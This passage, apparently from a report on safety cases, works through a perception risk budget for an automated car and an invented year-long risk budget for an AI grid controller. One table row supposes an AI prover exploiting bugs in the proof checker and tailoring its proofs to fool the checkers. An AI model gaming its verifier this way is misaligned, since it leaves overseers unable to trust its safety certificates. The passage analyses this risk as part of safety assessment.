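Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, provide a worked example of a residual term. They treat the permitted probability of a crash caused by faulty perception as a "risk budget" and divide it among hazard patterns, with a residual for crashes that fit no pattern. Their case study covers one pattern, in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle and its laser-based detector fails to see it:

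1. Losing 0.48 seconds of braking can cause a crash. That is five frames at ten frames per second. The tracking software remembers a vehicle for nine missed frames, so a crash needs at least 14 misses.
2. In tests, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence gives 6.7% and 11%.
3. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is 1.15 × 10^-5 in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10^-3 in crowded ones.
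4. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives 9.98 × 10^-5 per approach.
5. One approach ends every 500 metres, or in about 0.22% of frames. Every approach with 14 misses counts as a crash. The product is 2.20 × 10^-7.

The final result is γ_res + 2.20 × 10^-7. Salay and colleagues leave the residual, γ_res, as a symbol because they analysed only one pattern.

This small number is a probability per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, it allows a crash about every 126 hours of driving. The true rate should be lower if misses are independent, because the calculation assumes a stopped car at every junction. Still, a budget entry is easy to misread without its time period.

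Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total, although the detector did slightly better in them. Their share is large because only 67 test frames were crowded, which makes the margin wide. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same miss rate, the crowded-scene bound would fall almost ninefold. Engineers can use an itemized budget to see where more data would help most.

The independence assumption is the weakest step. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If every miss lasted for the whole approach, the figure for ordinary scenes would rise nearly 6,000-fold, from 1.15 × 10^-5 to 6.7%. The result also leaves out the chance that the 99% margins are too small.

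They also suggest a possible basis for γ_res. An American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. Using this figure assumes, as they state, that data about human drivers apply to automated ones. This is doubtful because a computer can fail to see a parked car that any driver would notice. The 0.6% is also a fraction of crashes, so one would need a crash rate to convert it before adding it to a probability per frame. For these reasons, leaving γ_res as a symbol was better than setting it to 0.6%.

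### The grid budget

The complete budget for the grid controller uses the cost-minimising shares for the three numbered terms. The entries are invented, like the other engineering figures in the example, but each is listed with the kind of evidence it would need.

| Entry | Bound for the year | Grade of support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-model risk p | 2 × 10^-5 | Theorem under stated assumptions | A proof inside the world model |
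| False certificate accepted by accident | 1 × 10^-5 | Measured frequency | 1.5 million comparable certificates rechecked, none false |
| Foreseen exit from the declared range, then a failed handover | 4 × 10^-5 | Structured expert judgement | Experts put such exits at 1% or less; 2,200 handover trials under those conditions, none failed |
| **Numbered part** | **7 × 10^-5** | **Structured expert judgement** | The weakest of the three grades |
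| World-model error | r_W | No defensible number | None that limits it |
| Death while the specification holds | r_G | No defensible number | Four experts: 10^-4 to 10^-1 |
| Verifier bug that the AI prover exploits | r_U | Structured expert judgement, as a range | 10^-5 if the AI can't tailor its proof to the checkers, 10^-2 if it can |
| Unforeseen exit from the declared range | r_D | No defensible number | None that limits it |
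| **Total** | **7 × 10^-5 + r_W + r_G + r_U + r_D** | **No defensible number** | |

The trial counts allow for the doubt that remains after testing, so they are larger than the usual 95% rule would give. The 1% for foreseen exits is an expert judgement that an assessor could realistically check, because about 300 correct answers would support 99% reliability. The third entry therefore multiplies two moderate probabilities instead of requiring someone to estimate 4 × 10^-5 directly.

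The harm bound of 10^-4 holds if the four terms total at most 3 × 10^-5. Even the lowest expert estimate for r_G is more than three times that limit, so the operator can't claim the bound.

Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence to executives in pictures more than in text. A bar chart would suit the numbered part, as long as the four symbols appear as bars with no upper end. If the regulator reads only one sentence, it should contain both halves of the result:

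> We can support a limit of 7 in 100,000 on the chance that this controller causes a death this year through the failures we can quantify, partly by expert judgement. We have no reliable limit for errors in our model of the grid, dangers missing from our safety rules, flaws in the proof checker that the AI might exploit, or changes nobody has foreseen. We therefore cannot claim that the total risk is below 1 in 10,000.
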